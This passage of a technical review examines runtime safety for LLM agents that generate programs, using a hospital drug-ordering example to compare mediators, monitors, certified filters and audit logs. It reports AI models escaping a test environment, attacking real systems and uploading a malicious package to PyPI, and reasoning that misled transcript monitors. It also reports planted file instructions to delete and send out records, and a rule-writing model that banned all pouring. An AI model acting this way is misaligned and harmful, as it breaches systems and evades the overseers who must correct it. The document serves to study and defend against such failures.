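| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to. | A call to `order_drug` is clearly an order. A changed database row could be an order or a cancellation. |
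| Spec-input observability | The mediator can see everything the rule depends on. | It sees the orders that staff enter by hand. |
| Correlatability | The mediator can match effects to requests and put them in order. | When two programs run at once, it knows which request each order belongs to. |
| Completeness | No effect can bypass the mediator. | The program has no other route to the pharmacy. |
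| Outcome enumerability | The mediator has a full list of possible results. | The list includes a partly filled order as well as acceptance and refusal. |
| Explicit durability | Saving data so that it survives a crash is a separate operation that the mediator can check. | The mediator confirms that the ordering system has stored the order permanently. |

Meeting the first three conditions depends mostly on the level at which the mediator works. In a file system, creating a folder and deleting one can produce the same kind of disk write, which no longer carries information about who requested it. A mediator at that level would have to reconstruct much of the file system to interpret these writes. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend placing the mediator at the level of the operations that the specification describes. For the hospital, these are drug orders rather than changes to database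 rows. Engineers can usually meet the other three conditions at any level.

### Does a mediator make proofs unnecessary?

Hu and colleagues argue that a proof covers one program, so every regenerated program needs a new proof. The mediator depends only on the specification, so its guarantee still holds when a model rewrites the driver. They add that a proof can fail silently, for instance if it relies on an incomplete description of the hardware or if the code that runs differs from the proved code.

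Hu and colleagues are right that each new program needs its own proof, but a solver can check each short dosing program in seconds, so repetition is a weak reason for the hospital to give up checking programs in advance. The mediator also relies on assumptions, including that its specification is correct and that the code performing each effect is reliable. They acknowledge this and do not claim that their design needs less trusted code. If the hospital changes a rule, engineers have to verify the mediator again.

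Unlike a mediator, a static check also covers the whole program before any of it runs. In the split-dose loop, the mediator refuses the third order only after the first two have gone through, which leaves the patient with part of a schedule that nobody chose. A static check would have rejected the program before the first order. Hu and colleagues themselves see a role for verification in making most proposals correct, so that the mediator seldom has to refuse one.

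This is a position paper, with no implementation, measurements or machine-checked proof. It leaves open how large the mediator would be, how much delay it would add, and what to do about a driver that never proposes anything.

### When an approved action has the wrong result

A mediator may approve an order without knowing everything the order will change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A trigger, a database rule that runs automatically when data changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved. The action was allowed and the database reports success, but the result is wrong. In the hospital, a trigger could turn a single dose into a daily repeat order.

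The EffectMatch system checks the result of an action before the database saves it. The person or application giving approval first lists the exact changes the action may make. EffectMatch then runs the action in a transaction, which the database can still undo, and collects every change, including those made by triggers. It saves the result only if the two lists match exactly. Otherwise, it undoes everything and stops any later step that depends on the action.

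Reviewing the request alone cannot work as well as checking the results. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical beforehand, but one task in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A reviewer who approves *x* of the harmless tasks must also approve their *x* harmful twins, and so can block at most 38 − *x* of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that limit, approving 8 harmless tasks and blocking 30 harmful ones. Checking the results allowed all 38 harmless tasks and blocked all 38 harmful ones.

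In another test, Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct results of 12 business tasks in advance and then introduced faults. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. A simpler system that undid a task only after an error message accepted all 117 wrong results. EffectMatch also made no mistakes on a larger set of 206 tasks, but the approved results for that set came from earlier correct runs, so the test assumed that the right answer was already known. In a separate test, the checks added about a millisecond to a typical task.

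Listing the approved changes is the hard part in practice. It is easy for a single drug order, which should produce one new entry with a known patient, drug, dose and time, but an open-ended request may have no such list. Many outside services also cannot hold a result for inspection, so for those services EffectMatch can only compare the result afterwards and stop later steps. The hospital would therefore want its pharmacy system to keep each order pending until the check had passed.

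### Signed components

An organization that runs code from elsewhere may want the code to come with evidence of what it can do. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) compiles the steps of an agent's workflow to WebAssembly, a format in which a program must list every outside function it can call. McCann allows only functions that process data or add a proposed effect to a list, and other software decides whether to carry out the proposals. A signed certificate is tied to the exact program, so changing the program invalidates the certificate. Before each run, the harness verifies the signature and rechecks the program's list of functions. Together, these checks took about 40 microseconds in tests.

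The certificate shows that a program cannot perform effects itself, but not that its proposals are sensible. McCann works for Mashin, the company behind the system, and the proofs are on paper and have not been machine-checked.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes similar evidence for *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs and comes with signed results from three kinds of check. The harness repeats the checks at startup instead of trusting the supplier. Metere's proof assumes that the tool analyzing the scripts never misses an effect, but the released tool searches for known patterns and could miss an unfamiliar effect. The paper also lists three remaining risks: an agent can reveal secrets in an ordinary message, conditions can change between a check and the action,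 and someone can pressure a person into approving a request.

A hospital that checks a generated program and runs it a moment later gains little by signing it. Signatures are more useful for the tools and the mediator, which stay in use longer and may come from outside suppliers.

### Harm within the permissions granted

L3M's designers assume that an attacker may take complete control of the model through text it reads. The grant then limits the damage, but the model can still do anything the grant allows. In the hospital, a program could order a dose that is within the 600 mg limit but too high for a particular patient. Comparing the order with the doctor's request would catch the excessive dose, but not a mistake in the request itself.

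Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A program that can read a patient's notes and contact any website can send the notes to a stranger. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing such work between two agents. The first can read private data but has no network access, while the second can use the network but receives only a *k*-byte message from the first. Since a byte is eight bits, the second agent can reveal at most 8*k* bits of private information, however much it sends out.

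This bound holds only if every message has the same length and the timing and number of messages carry no information. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit. Even a strict limit would not rule out harm, because a 20-byte message can hold a patient's number and a short diagnosis.

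## Monitoring and blocking actions as the program runs

A program can cause harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. Suppose a program orders 400 mg of drug D for a patient who has had none that day, then orders another 300 mg. A check that looks at each order separately would allow both, because each is below the 600 mg limit. A runtime monitor that adds up the doses would allow the first order but block the second, because it would bring the total to 700 mg.

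The hospital's mediator contains a monitor of this kind. Monitors can also cover actions that are not effects, such as reading a record. Some can replace an action or ask a person about it instead of blocking it.

### A monitor as a state machine

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines a monitor as a state machine. It has a starting state, a function that gives the next state for each new event, and a function that gives a verdict for each state. The harness then turns the verdict into a reaction, such as allowing or blocking the action. The hospital's rules need very little stored information:

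| Rule | What the monitor stores | When it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | The patient's total for the day, starting at zero | An order would take the total above 600 mg |
| Rule 2 | The patients whose allergy records the program has read | An order is for a patient not on this list |
| Rule 3 | The patient the request concerns | The program tries to read or change another patient's record |

The total for Rule 1 has to carry over from one program to the next, while the list for Rule 2 starts empty in each run.

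The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed effects. If it counted the blocked 300 mg, the total would be 700 mg and the monitor would refuse every later order that day, including a permissible 200 mg. Ferrando recommends keeping refused attempts in the audit record but judging new actions by the effects that happened.

The events a monitor receives limit how accurate it can be. If the harness reports that a program has read an allergy record but leaves out the patient's number, no monitor can apply Rule 2 correctly. Ferrando proves more generally that a monitor can give exact answers only if any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same answer. Filtering events can also change what a rule means. If an approval expires after six events and the operator stops sending routine diagnostic events to the monitor, each approval lasts longer.

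Ferrando gives four conditions under which blocking prevents every violation:

- Every effect passes through a point where the harness can hold it.
- The system finishes each decision and its effect before starting the next.
- The monitor rejects every effect that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the effect.

The second condition matters when two programs run at once. If a patient has had 200 mg and each program requests another 300 mg, the monitor could approve both because each order alone would bring the total to 500 mg, and the patient would get 800 mg. All four conditions also depend on preventing the agent's generated programs from altering the monitor or switching it off.

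### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a single run and stop it. Such a monitor can act only on the trace so far, so if it stops one program after a certain series of actions, it must stop every program that begins with the same series, whatever that program would have done next. It can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone later in the trace. The hospital's three rules are all safety properties.

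The rule "the patient eventually gets pain relief" is a *liveness property*. A monitor can never detect that a running program has broken it, because the program might still place the order, however long it has gone without doing so. Stopping the program would only guarantee that the order never came. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, such as "within an hour", but it can't prevent one by stopping the program, because the hour would still run out.

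Schneider's monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare different runs, such as a rule that an order must not depend on another patient's data. Checking that rule requires knowing what the program would have ordered if that data had been different.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold back actions and insert others. This could help with the split-dose loop, in which blocking the third order leaves the patient with part of a schedule. The monitor could hold all three orders and release them together only if they fit within the limit. But this works only if the program can continue without a real reply to its first order.

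### Simplex and the problem of a safe fallback

Control systems often do more than block a dangerous command, and some switch to a backup controller. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the machine's current condition, and switches to that controller before recovery becomes impossible. The safety argument rests on the simple controller and the decision module, so engineers don't have to prove the complex controller correct.

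Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated main controller and a backup based on the older control laws of the 747. In aviation the general approach is called *run-time assurance*, and ASTM International has published a standard for it, F3269. The US Air Force's F-16s use a related system to avoid hitting the ground. It continually predicts the aircraft's path. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and returns control to the pilot.

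Many software agents have no fallback action that is safe whatever the task, as pulling up is for an F-16 whatever the pilot's mission. A controller that could safely finish a doctor's request would have to understand the request, which is the job the hospital gave to the model. Engineers can also use the laws of motion to calculate when an aircraft can still recover, but no such laws describe a hospital's records.

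When a monitor blocks an action, it usually stops the program, which isn't always safe. A program might cancel a patient's old prescription and then have its order for the replacement blocked, leaving the patient with neither. The hospital's most realistic fallback is to stop the program, keep any unfinished changes pending and call a doctor, so it depends on a doctor answering in time.

### AgentSpec and rules written by hand

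Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for monitoring rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Rule 1 might look like this:

```
rule @limit_daily_dose
trigger order_drug
check
    exceeds_daily_limit
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes `exceeds_daily_limit` as an ordinary function, which can use the user's request and the whole run so far. If every condition is true when the event occurs, the system carries out the response. In this example, it asks a person to approve or refuse the order. It could also stop the agent, perform a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. The method assumes that someone has anticipated the danger and that the functions detect it correctly.

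The researchers tested AgentSpec in three settings. For code, they gave an agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, 58 of which human reviewers judged harmless. In many of the unflagged cases, the model had written a program without the intended flaw. Household robots without the rules completed hazardous tasks up to 79% of the time in some categories. The rules stopped all of these tasks, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the law in every run.

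These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested. In the coding test, the monitor also checked each program's text before the program ran, for example for web addresses outside an approved list. A program that assembled an address while running might escape this check, so the hospital would do better to trigger its rules on the tool calls a program actually makes.

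OpenAI's o1 could write many of the rules itself, and its rules caught 87% of risky code in cases it had not seen. But some were too broad or too narrow. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule against deleting important files covered only the files named in its examples.

### Agent-C and checks during generation

AgentSpec leaves the order of events to whoever writes the functions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rule language has built-in terms such as "before" and "after", much like temporal logic. In this language, Rule 2 would be roughly:

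```
before(order_drug(patient=p), True,
       r:read_allergies(patient=q),
       p == q && output(r) != "Error")
```

It requires every order to follow a successful reading of the same patient's record. Agent-C enforces such rules while the model is producing a tool call:

1. The model generates the tool's name and inputs, and Agent-C checks that the inputs have the right types.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and asks a solver whether any continuation of that trace could satisfy the rules.
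3. If one could, the call goes ahead. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty call and choose different words. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt, which costs more.

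Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfied the rules before a call, it still does after any call Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data between the check and the call, but in the hospital, a nurse could enter an order by hand during that time. Agent-C also has the limit Schneider described. If a rule requires a program to close every file it opens, Agent-C can end the run with an error when a file is still open, but it cannot force the model to close the file.

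The tests used τ-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline, plus 34 tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules. Conformance is the share of tasks without a violation.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
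| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 38% conformance without safeguards, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Perfect conformance follows from the proof if the formulas capture the policy. The number of completed tasks also rose, which is more informative because it shows that a model can often find a permitted action when the system rejects its first choice.

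This method does not carry over directly to generated programs. In the hospital's split-dose program, the model writes `order_drug` once, inside a loop, and the running code calls it three times. Agent-C's solver could still check each call as it happened, but the model would already have finished writing the code, so the system would have to block the call and request a new program rather than have the model generate a different call.

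### ProbGuard and predicted danger

Both of these systems intervene only when an action would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to intervene earlier. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but the danger grows as the robot takes on other tasks.

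ProbGuard describes the state at each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each state led to another in recorded runs. In one case, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, 31 of 184 transitions (about 17%) led to a state with the stove on. These counts produce a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard adds a small amount to the count of every possible transition so that it does not treat transitions missing from the records as impossible.

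During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose robots left the kitchen with the stove on in 100 recorded cases and came back in time in 70 of them. With a threshold of 80%, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as a robot left with the stove on.

In driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that produced no false alarms. With household robots, prompting the model again after a warning cut unsafe behavior by 65% and kept 80% of the tasks that the unmonitored robots had completed. Stopping the robot instead cut unsafe behavior by up to 94%, but the robots completed fewer tasks.

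Early warning would suit the split-dose problem, since the monitor could react before the first order. But the prediction is reliable only if future runs resemble the recorded ones and the chosen facts capture everything relevant. Even then, it is only a probability, and the hospital has no reason to rely on it for Rule 1, which simple addition can enforce exactly.

### A filter certified for any model

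ProbGuard's chain describes how a particular agent tends to behave, so it can become inaccurate when the vendor replaces the model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) avoids this by modeling only how the environment responds. Baheri and Wei build a filter that lists which kinds of action an agent may take in each state, then calculate an upper bound on the risk of harm for any agent that keeps to the list, including one trying to cause harm.

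The calculation uses logs of ordinary runs. For each state *s* and action *a*, the logs show how often each result followed. Since the true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, the method considers every set of probabilities within a certain distance of them:

β = √((2/*n*) × ln((2^*k* − 2) × *R*/δ))

Here *n* is the number of observations used, *k* the number of possible results, *R* the number of state-action pairs with uncertain results, and δ the accepted chance that the method's estimates are wrong. With 4,000 observations, two possible results, 15 such pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.057. The estimated probability of any one result can then be off by up to half of β, so a result that occurred 12% of the time in the logs could have a true probability as high as about 14.8%.

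Next, the method works backwards from the end of the task. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the greatest possible risk of harm in the next *k* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is already unsafe and 0 if the agent has stopped safely. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other state. For each additional step:

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the maximum, over permitted actions *a* and plausible probabilities *q*, of Σ *q*(*s*′) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

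The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. If the risk from the starting state is too high, the method removes actions from the permitted list one at a time until the risk falls within the chosen budget. When the logs contain too few examples of an action, the method assigns it the worst possible result, so it can block a dangerous action that never appeared in the logs.

The certificate depends on four main assumptions:

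- The chosen facts and the action contain everything that affects the probabilities of the next state.
- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent acts.

Someone must also list every result each action could have. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test of the first assumption, but it can show only that the chosen facts are inadequate, not that they are sufficient. A half-changed prescription would break the third assumption.

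The first test of the method used a small grid where the true risk could be calculated. The certified upper bound on the risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. In repeat runs with 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

A second test used simulated files and logs from 4,000 runs by an agent that never did anything dangerous. The filter had to forbid only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action. A simpler method treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. Under this method, an agent designed to cause harm succeeded every time.

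Baheri and Wei put the same filter around a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen models, each for 150 runs. In 39 of the 150, a file contained planted instructions to delete and send out records. Some models caused harm in more than 70% of runs without the filter, but no agent caused harm in the 1,050 runs with it. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts the average failure rate below about 0.3% and each agent's rate below 2%. One model's success rate rose from 3% to 39% because, when the filter blocked an unauthorized change, the model got the confirmation it had skipped. Another model never completed a task, with or without the filter.

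The certificate's main advantage for the hospital is that it would remain valid if the model changed, as a verified mediator would. But how much safety it guarantees depends on the bound. A certified risk of 7.2%, as on the grid, would allow 720 harmful tasks out of 10,000 a day. In the file test, the bound rounded to zero.

The four methods require different preparation and react differently to a new model:

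| Method | What people supply | Time needed | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules and the functions that check them | 1 to 3 ms per check | The same rules apply |
| Agent-C | Rules and functions that read the tools' data | A solver check for each proposed call, plus any repeated generation | The same rules apply |
| ProbGuard | Relevant facts and recorded runs | Under 50 ms for robots, about 100 ms for driving | The operator should record new runs |
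| Baheri and Wei's filter | Relevant facts, possible results and logs | A few seconds to build, then a lookup for each action | The certificate still applies if nothing else changes |

### How strong the evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and rated the evidence with GRADE, a system from medicine. They started each claim at "High" and lowered it one level for each of four problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, tests unlike real use, and too little data.

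The evidence is rated "Moderate" for two of the nine main claims in the field and "Very Low" for the other seven. "Very Low" means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The seven include the claim, based on AgentSpec and Agent-C, that runtime enforcement can achieve 100% conformance, and the claim that ProbGuard can warn of violations without false alarms. Most of these seven claims rest on a single study in one or two simulated settings.

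The review has weaknesses too. One person chose the studies, and a repeat search in September found ten eligible papers that the first had missed. Its table of overheads lists ProbGuard's as unquantified, although the developers report it. These errors don't affect its main criticism, that other researchers have rarely repeated the tests.

### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) claims that blocking unsafe actions does not lead to safe, successful tasks. This is one of the claims with a very low rating. The researchers ran two fairly small open-weight models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with 2,970 runs in all. In the protected version, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier received the policy and checked each action before it ran. If it rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections the system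 let the last proposal through.

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. Yet in all four combinations of model and task type, the protected agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
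|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero, and the verifier did not raise it much, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success. The clearer drawback was extra computation, since the planner and verifier together multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

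Sah and colleagues blame the models' inability to find a permitted alternative after a refusal, and their tendency to invent identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the simulated system accepted it.

The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the verifier had stopped nearly all the violations that counted, unsafe completions should have fallen sharply, but on GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks they fell only from 21.2% to 20.9%. The verifier probably missed most of the invented identifiers, which the final audit found in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted identifiers as invented if the agent had not retrieved them from the database, which could include an order number the customer had supplied.

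Nobody has repeated the experiment exactly, and later studies have mixed results. *AgentS4D* (2026) supports the distinction between finishing a task and finishing it safely. In its tests of agents working with files and other office tools, 97% of unsafe runs still completed the task. It did not test what happens when a monitor blocks the unsafe actions.

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it intervened in 78% of tool calls. On a set of office tasks where no attack had succeeded even without protection, it lowered task success from 26% to 16%. The monitor relied on a small language model's judgment, as Sah and colleagues' verifier did.

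Monitors that apply exact rules have done better. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested one on a newer version of τ-bench, where the monitor blocked all 1,702 calls that its policy prohibited. When the agent received an explanation of each refusal, it completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the monitor, a difference that could be due to chance. When refusals came without an explanation, it completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which blocking raised task success, because the blocked actions would have corrupted data the agent needed later.

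The later results therefore confirm that monitoring can add time and reduce the number of tasks completed, but they do not show that the rate of tasks completed safely must stay near zero. They probably differ from the earlier results because of stronger models, exact rules and better explanations of refusals. In the hospital example, a useful refusal message would state that the patient has had 400 mg and that the program may order at most 200 mg more. The model could then write a new program for the remaining dose instead of repeating the whole schedule.

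## Auditing programs that were run once and discarded

Checks before and during a run will miss some harmful actions, either because a check fails or because no rule covers them. An auditor looks for these actions afterwards by examining past runs. With ordinary software, the auditor can read the code in use to work out how it handled last month's cases. The hospital has no such code, because its agent writes a new program for each task. To investigate one patient's orders for 650 mg last Tuesday, the auditor needs the programs that placed them, out of about 10,000 that ran that day, and the data those programs received.

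### Choosing which runs to examine

A script can compare every stored trace with the hospital's three rules and find violations that the live checks missed. Usually only a person can recognize harm that no rule describes, and a person can read only a sample of the traces. Suppose 20 of a quarter's 900,000 runs did something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 20/900,000)^3,000).

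A random sample of runs is good for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it rarely catches an uncommon one. The auditor can catch more of these by adding runs with warning signs, such as refused orders, daily totals just under the limit, or approvals that took less than a second. Searching for warning signs finds only what someone thought to look for, so the random sample is still worth reading.

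Even a large review can miss incidents if it starts from an incomplete set of runs. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own logged test runs, and that it found three incidents involving real outside systems. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that the review had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January.

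Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The hospital could avoid the original problem by numbering every run as it starts, so that an auditor can tell whether any are missing.

### What to keep from each run

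An auditor needs enough of a run to reconstruct it:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Request | What the doctor asked for, and when |
| Model version and settings | Which generator wrote the program, and which other runs may share its faults |
| Prompt | What instructions and other text the model received, including any that an attacker planted |
| Generated program | Which steps the program could take, including branches that did not run |
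| Inputs | Which patient, date and other values the program started with |
| Tool results | What the program read, such as the day's total and the allergy list |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and what they saw when they did |
| Effects | What changed outside the program, and which attempts failed |

The log should also identify the versions of the harness, the mediator and the rules, because an order within today's limit may have exceeded last month's.

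Suppose the split-dose program had run before the hospital installed its mediator. The effects would show three orders of 150 mg after an earlier one of 200 mg. An auditor could see from the program's text that it checked the total only once, before the loop, and from the tool result that the total was then 200 mg. The auditor could conclude that the program was at fault. If the recorded tool result had been 0 mg, the same three orders would point to a fault in the ordering system, because the program would have had no record of the earlier dose.

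The record of effects should come from the mediator or the pharmacy. A generated program can print "order placed" after an order has failed.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is worth keeping, but it is weak evidence of why a model did something. In July Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as its written reasoning repeatedly stated. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such a strong claim based on that reasoning. Further tests suggested that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue the task. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts would have missed this, because the model's reasoning led them to treat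 the environment as simulated.

### Replaying a program and generating it again

To replay a run, the auditor executes the saved program in a sandbox with no connection to the pharmacy. Each time the program calls a tool, the sandbox returns the logged result. If the log also includes everything else that could vary, such as the time of day and any random numbers, the program will take the same steps as before. The auditor can then change one value, for example by setting the earlier dose to zero, and see what the program would have done.

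If the model is asked to write the program again, it may write a different one. A correct new program wouldn't show that the original was correct or that the log was wrong. Fifty new programs would give some idea of how often the model makes the mistake, provided the hospital used the original model, settings and prompt.

Anthropic used this second method in its investigation, restarting models from points in the original transcripts. One internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. The original transcript accurately records what happened, but an auditor who relied on it alone might have thought the model would reliably stop.

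The researchers also edited the transcripts before restarting the models. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments need the original model, which the vendor may eventually withdraw, but the hospital could still replay a saved program.

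### Tamper-evident logs

Whoever is responsible for a mistake may want to change the record of it. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code, and with a good one nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same code. A log can use this to link its entries:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code for the log up to that point, and H is the hash function. If someone changes Tuesday's order from 150 mg to 100 mg, the code for that entry and every later code change.

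An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate all the later codes too. To prevent this, the hospital can send the latest code to an outside organization every hour. The administrator could then avoid being caught only if they rewrote nothing but entries made since the last code was sent.

Checking one entry this way requires recalculating the codes for everything after it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the codes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one code represents the whole log. If the hospital made 200,000 entries a day, it could prove that an entry belonged to that day's log by supplying 18 other codes, so an auditor investigating one patient wouldn't need to see anyone else's entries.

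These methods show that nobody has altered an entry since the log received it, but the entry may have been false from the start. The fixed software around the program should therefore write the log, as it does in L3M. The log may also omit an effect, so the auditor should compare it with the pharmacy's records and look for orders that appear in only one of them.

### Architectures designed for auditability

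*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an agent system designed around a log that nobody can edit. Each agent sees only part of the system's data and can only propose changes. A "meta-agent" sees all the data and accepts a change only if the system's rules would still hold. It adds one log entry for each decision. If it refuses a change, the entry names the rule that the change would have broken; if it accepts, the entry contains the new state and proof that the rules still hold.

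In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000. One agent requests $45,000 and another requests $60,000. Separate checks could approve both, as with two programs ordering drugs at once. The meta-agent handles the requests one after the other, so it refuses the second, and an auditor can find out why without reading either agent's code.

Sterling proves that the rules always hold and that the log records every decision, and provides working code for two uses, including healthcare billing. The proofs apply to a mathematical description of the system, and Sterling recommends additional safeguards because real software has bugs. The proofs also don't cover the confidentiality of the log or the accuracy of outside information. For the hospital, this log would show why the mediator refused a 300 mg order, but finding out why a program requested it would also require the generated program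 and its tool results.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in agents has to rest on *trajectory evidence*, which is evidence about whole runs rather than single outputs or components. This is because the same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions, and many failures come from how components interact. The paper classifies 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. The largest group, 105 papers, was about evaluating behavior. Only 14 were mainly about time, which includes how behavior holds up over long runs and after updates.

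These figures measure the amount of published research, not its quality, and a single reviewer chose the papers. Still, the neglected subject is important to auditors, who have to decide whether last quarter's runs are evidence about an agent that has since changed. Mirto and colleagues call for audit-ready records, but the medical and industrial examples in their paper were made up for illustration, so they can't show whether such records would work in practice.

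### Patient privacy and the EU AI Act

A complete log of the hospital agent would amount to a second set of medical records. European data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But an auditor would prefer a record of everything, and deleting data from a log that nobody can edit is difficult.

The hospital could store a reference to the patient's record instead of a copy. The reference has to identify the exact version the program read, because a nurse may have added an allergy since then. Replacing sensitive values with their hashes may not hide them if there are few possible values. If a patient's weight is a whole number from 1 to 150 kg, anyone can hash all 150 possibilities and see which one matches.

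The hospital can also encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and calculate the log's codes from the encrypted text. To delete the data, it destroys the key. The chain of codes remains intact, but nobody can read that patient's entries or replay the runs. The simplest protection is for programs to read less data. A program that requests only today's orders for one drug leaves much less in the log than one that downloads the whole record.

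Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

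These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The later date would probably apply to the hospital agent if it counted as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and it does not mention generated programs. A hospital might argue that recording the time and result of each run was enough, but such a log would have done little to explain the split-dose error. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since some injuries come to light later and a court may order the hospital to disclose its records.

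### Human approval as a control

Evidence from coding agents suggests that an approval in the log often does not mean that a person considered the action and took responsibility for it. L3M's designers cited a 93% approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, which mentions it in passing and gives no sample, period or method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

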